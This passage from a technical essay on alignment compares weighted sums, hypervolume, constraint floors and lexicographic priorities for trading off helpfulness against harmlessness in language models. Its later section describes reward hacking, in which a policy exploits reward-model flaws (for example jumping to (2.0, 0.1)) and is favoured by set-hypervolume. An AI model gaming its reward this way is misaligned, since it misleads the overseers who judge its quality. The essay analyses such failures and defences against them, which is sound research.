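This is a weighted sum whose weights change. If harmlessness is 0.2, the floor is 0.3 and $\eta = 0.5$, each adjustment adds 0.05 to the multiplier $\lambda$. The pressure to improve harmlessness keeps growing until the policy reaches the floor, and $\lambda$ shrinks above it. A raised reference point instead applies no pressure below the floor and the most pressure just above it.

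A small error in the multiplier $\lambda$ can change the policy a lot. In the paper's toy example, with $\beta = 0.05$, one response scores 1 for helpfulness and the other 0, and the floor allows the first at most 30% of the time. The starting policy already gives it 30% of the time, so the policy should stay as it is, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the best policy would give the first response 76% of the time. Ordinary updates kept oscillating in this example, while a version that predicts the next step and corrects for it converged. The corrected version also got better helpfulness and safety scores on a 7-billion-parameter model, but the test used step sizes chosen to make the ordinary method unstable.

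Constrained training requires that some policy exceed every floor by a margin, so it doesn't help when no policy can meet all the floors. A floor on an average also permits harm on individual prompts. For example, a policy that scores 0.1 on a fifth of the prompts and 0.35 on the rest averages 0.3, which meets a floor of 0.3. Hypervolumes and weighted sums of average rewards have the same weakness.

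The developer also has to know where to set the floor. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) maximise one objective with lower bounds on the others and observe that the right bounds are unknown in practice. Their algorithm regularly resets each bound to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. This avoids a search for the right bounds, but it does not set an absolute minimum. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy drops to the bound every time, a level of 0.6 becomes 0.54, then 0.49. A company that needs an absolute minimum would have to keep the bound fixed.

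Agnihotri and colleagues also apply the bounds to a pessimistic estimate of each secondary objective. Estimation errors matter more for a floor than for the objective being maximised, because enforcing a floor requires the actual value, while maximising mainly requires ranking responses correctly.

Constrained training can still produce a range of policies. A developer can train three policies with floors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and all three are fit for release if training meets the floors. Each floor also selects one point on a straight front, where a weighted sum can give every point the same score. For a developer with a firm minimum, this seems a better way to build a set of policies than maximising hypervolume.

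### Strict priorities

Some people want a stricter rule, under which no gain in helpfulness can make up for a loss of harmlessness. This ordering is lexicographic, meaning that options are compared on harmlessness first and helpfulness only breaks ties. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes levels of this kind, under which a robot would refuse an instruction to fetch coffee if obeying it meant breaking a higher-level rule against killing.

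No single number can represent an ordering that puts harmlessness first and uses helpfulness only to break ties, if both scores vary continuously. Suppose a function $U$ did. At each level of harmlessness, $U$ would have to rise as helpfulness went from 0 to 1, so its values at 0 and 1 would be the ends of an interval. The intervals for different levels could not overlap, because everything at a higher level beats everything at a lower one. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, and there would be at least as many fractions as levels of harmlessness. This is impossible, because fractions can be listed one by one and a continuous range of levels cannot. Neither a weighted sum nor hypervolume can therefore represent the ordering.

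On a coarse scale, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10, a weighted sum and hypervolume can both rank policies strictly by harmlessness first and helpfulness second. The weighted sum does this if it counts harmlessness ten times as much as helpfulness. The hypervolume of a single policy does it if the reference point is 0 on harmlessness and −81 on helpfulness. The closest case is then harmlessness 10 with helpfulness 1, which has a volume of 10 × 82 = 820, against 9 × 91 = 819 for harmlessness 9 with helpfulness 10.

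The strict order has unattractive results, because it ranks harmlessness of 0.601 with helpfulness of zero above harmlessness of 0.600 with helpfulness of 0.9. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, use a milder definition, in which the model must reach a threshold on the first objective before training improves the second. They consider exact optimisation in this order infeasible for neural networks, so they approximate it. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them itself and writes an improved one. They then pair these responses and train the model to favour the more harmless response in each pair, or the more helpful one if the two tie on harmlessness.

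The approximation weakens the priority because it gives each pair a weight that grows with the difference between the two responses' total scores. If one response scores 8 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness and the other scores 7 and 5, the totals are equal and the weight is zero. The pair then has no effect on training, even though the priority was meant to determine which response is preferred.

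Their results also suggest that few people would want a strict priority on harmlessness. GPT-4o scored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts from the WildGuard safety dataset. The model trained by imitation scored 9.79 for harmlessness and 3.20 for helpfulness, while the model trained with SPA scored 8.85 and 6.22. A strict priority on harmlessness selects the imitation model, but many developers would probably choose the SPA model. The product of the two scores also favours SPA, 55 to 31.

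Huang and colleagues criticise HaM and other methods for seeking compromises that can erode safety. A developer with a firm safety threshold has reason to share that worry, but Huang and colleagues' own method makes a similar compromise on WildGuard.

### Policies that nobody should release

A set of policies that covers the front includes some from its least harmless end. On the straight front used earlier, with the reference point at (0, 0), the five policies that maximise hypervolume have harmlessness of 0.83, 0.67, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. One HaM head gave dangerous answers to questions about violence and self-harm, while another avoided such answers.

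How dangerous this is depends on who chooses the policy. Mukherjee and colleagues leave the choice to a "decision maker" but don't say who that is. If the developer's safety team chooses, the company can avoid releasing the worst policies. If every user can choose, someone with bad intentions can pick the least harmless policy, and the people it harms may have had no say in the choice.

The developer can withhold the last two policies and release the other three, but this wastes two fifths of the set. Training HaM's unsafe heads also changed the transformer they share with the released ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the released heads less safe.

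Raising the harmlessness reference to 0.3 before training makes better use of the set. The best five policies then have harmlessness between 0.42 and 0.88. Hypervolume favours policies that stay clear of the floor, which was a drawback for the company that wanted Borderline, but here it provides a safety margin against measurement error.

A range of weighted sums has the same problem if one of them puts all the weight on helpfulness. When Agnihotri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on helpfulness alone, its normalised scores averaged 0.76 for helpfulness and −0.23 for harmlessness, compared with 0.39 and 0.17 for their constrained method. A developer who trains a separate model for each weighting can leave out the helpfulness-only model, but rewarded soups require it because they start from policies trained on each reward alone.

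### Disagreement about a single objective

Maximising hypervolume spreads policies over the trade-offs between objectives, but users may also disagree about what counts as good on a single objective. Suppose half of an assistant's users rate detailed answers 1 for helpfulness and short answers 0, and the other half give the opposite ratings. Both styles average 0.5. If they are also equally harmless, a policy that gives detailed answers and one that gives short answers have the same reward vector. Adding the second policy to the set then adds no volume, even though offering both would satisfy all the users instead of half.

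Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons describes a "mythical" user. This user may not favour the answer that is best on average. Suppose people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in value multiplied by 5. For 60% of users, answer P is worth 0.5 and answer Q is worth 0.1. For the rest, P is worth 0 and Q is worth 1. P wins 53% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. But Q is worth 0.46 on average and P only 0.30, because the minority's preference is much stronger.

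Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best attainable average value and the one a method achieves. Let $s$ be the multiplier, which was 5 in the example. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

in some populations, however many users take part. For $s = 5$ this is about 2.5, so the method may get only 40% of the attainable value. For large $s$, the usual training on a reward model has at least about twice this distortion without a KL limit, and with one the distortion can grow exponentially in $s$. These are worst cases, and real populations may be much kinder.

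Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, has a better guarantee. Its distortion is close to the lower bound for large $s$, with or without a KL limit, but it still produces one policy for everybody.

The best way to make hypervolume represent a trade-off between groups is to give each group its own helpfulness model. In the first example, the detailed policy then scores (1, 0) and the short one (0, 1). With the reference point at −0.5 on both axes, one policy covers an area of 0.75 and the two together cover 1.25, so the second is worth adding. But this requires knowing which group each user belongs to. Gölz and colleagues note that comparisons may come without labels, with as few as one per user, which leaves no way to sort users into groups. Weighted sums have the same problem, and separate reward models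 would help them in the same way.

### Different trade-offs for different prompts

The right balance can also depend on the prompt. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) argues that the order of priority among helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness should shift with the context, the user and the field. Technical details about a security flaw can help a defender or an attacker, and a doctor's honest answer can cause distress.

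A policy's average rewards cannot express such a preference. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has a cautious response and an open one, scored for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Prompt | Cautious response | Open response |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a dose of medicine | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.7) |
| Request for a violent scene in a novel | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.2) |

A developer might want a model to be cautious about medicine and open in fiction, where a low harmlessness score matters less. Suppose this policy has average rewards of (0.4, 0.55), while the reverse policy, open about medicine and cautious in fiction, has average rewards of (0.55, 0.8). The reverse policy dominates, so neither a weighted sum with fixed positive weights nor the hypervolume of average rewards would select the policy the developer wants.

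Weights that change with the prompt solve this. Putting 80% of the weight on harmlessness for the medical question and 20% for the novel selects the wanted response in each case. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict such weights. Several reward models score responses that people preferred, and a softmax function turns each response's scores into target weights for training. At a temperature of 1, for example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 88% and 12%.

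When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with four reward models, using predicted weights instead of equal ones raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 44.83% to 50.35% and the unadjusted win rate on Arena-Hard from 44.2% to 63.5%. This is good evidence against equal weights, but better-chosen fixed weights might have closed some of the gap. Ordinary PPO with one reward model got 55.3% on Arena-Hard, well above the equally weighted sum.

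The target weights are also questionable. A preferred response may score highly on truthfulness because nearly every response to that prompt does, so the score is little evidence of how much truthfulness mattered. Adding 2 to every score from the second reward model would change the weights from 88% and 12% to 50% each, even though it leaves every preference probability under the Bradley–Terry formula unchanged.

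Liu and colleagues present a theorem to show that predicted weights are better than fixed ones. As printed, it gives only lower bounds on how far each policy falls short of the best one. The bound for predicted weights shrinks with more data, but the shortfall itself could stay large, so the theorem does not prove the claim.

Maximising hypervolume separately for each prompt, as Deist and colleagues did, gives a range of responses from which a network like this one could choose. The developer would still need to find the rule for choosing, which is the hard part.

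### Qualities without a reward model

The discussion so far has assumed that the important qualities have scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how alignment compresses a rich set of values into a few numbers. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta's preference data for Llama 2 focused on two qualities, helpfulness and safety. In a reward space with only those two axes, honesty about uncertainty affects hypervolume only if it changes one of the scores.

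Leaving out an objective undermines hypervolume's main attraction, its agreement with dominance. Suppose one policy scores (0.80, 0.60) on two measured objectives and another scores (0.81, 0.61). The second dominates the first, so the first adds no volume to a set that contains the second. But if the first would score 0.9 on honesty, which wasn't measured, and the second would score 0.2, most people would want to keep the first. With honesty as a third objective, neither would dominate the other.

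A weighted sum has the same gap, since leaving out a reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A KL penalty offers some protection, because a policy that stays close to its starting point keeps much of its unmeasured behaviour. HaM's objective has no KL penalty, but training on existing responses also limits how far its policies can drift.

Adding a reward model for each missing quality makes dominance less useful for choosing between policies. If 100 policies had independent random scores on each objective, about 5 would be non-dominated with two objectives, 14 with three and 28 with four. Real scores are not independent, but the choice still tends to get harder with each new objective. Good data for training these reward models are also scarce. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that reward models trained on separate attributes often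 score less accurately than models trained on plain comparisons, which are easier to collect in large numbers.

### Reward-model errors at the ends of the front

Where a reward model exists, training may exploit its mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large reward model stood in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised policies against those models. The smaller model's reward kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then often fell. Bigger reward models and more data reduced the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises checking the final system against fresh human judgements.

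When there are several rewards, how much an exploit raises the objective depends on how the objective combines them. Suppose a policy scores (0.5, 0.5) and then learns to exploit a flaw in the helpfulness reward model, which moves its scores to (2.0, 0.1). An equally weighted average rises from 0.5 to 1.05. The volume of the single policy falls from 0.25 to 0.20, so maximising it avoids this particular exploit. But suppose the developer keeps the first policy and wants to add a second to the set. The exploiting policy adds 0.15 to the volume, while an alternative at (0.7, 0.3) that doesn't exploit the flaw adds only 0.06. Maximising the hypervolume of a set can therefore favour a policy that single-policy maximisation would have rejected.

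*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* argues that several objectives make exploitation harder, because a poor response is less likely to score well when the policy has to improve on all attributes at once. This applies best to balanced policies. Near an end of the front, one reward dominates training and the others constrain the policy very little, much like training on a single reward.

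The limited direct evidence fits this pattern. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, held-out reward models gave lower scores to the harmlessness-heavy policies. Those policies were produced using weights rather than hypervolume, so the problem is not specific to hypervolume. Mukherjee and colleagues evaluated HaM with the same reward models that supplied its training rewards, so their results cannot show whether HaM has this problem.

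One defence is to stop raising a reward once it is no longer reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how Moskovitz and colleagues did this with constrained training. They looked for the reward level beyond which true quality declines, then trained the policy to reach that level and stay there. Their experiments used several rewards.

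Hypervolume can also use such ceilings. If helpfulness above 0.8 counts as 0.8, the exploiting policy adds 0.03 to the set's hypervolume and the honest one still adds 0.06. A weighted sum can use the same ceilings. Finding the ceilings requires training runs and a judge more trustworthy than the reward model, and the safe level for one reward may change when training also raises another.

Some reward models are also less reliable than others. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generation, hypothesises that policies mainly exploit the reward models that predict human preferences least accurately. In a weighted sum, the developer can limit the influence of an unreliable model by giving it a small weight. In the volume of a single policy, the developer can do this by giving its objective a smaller exponent.
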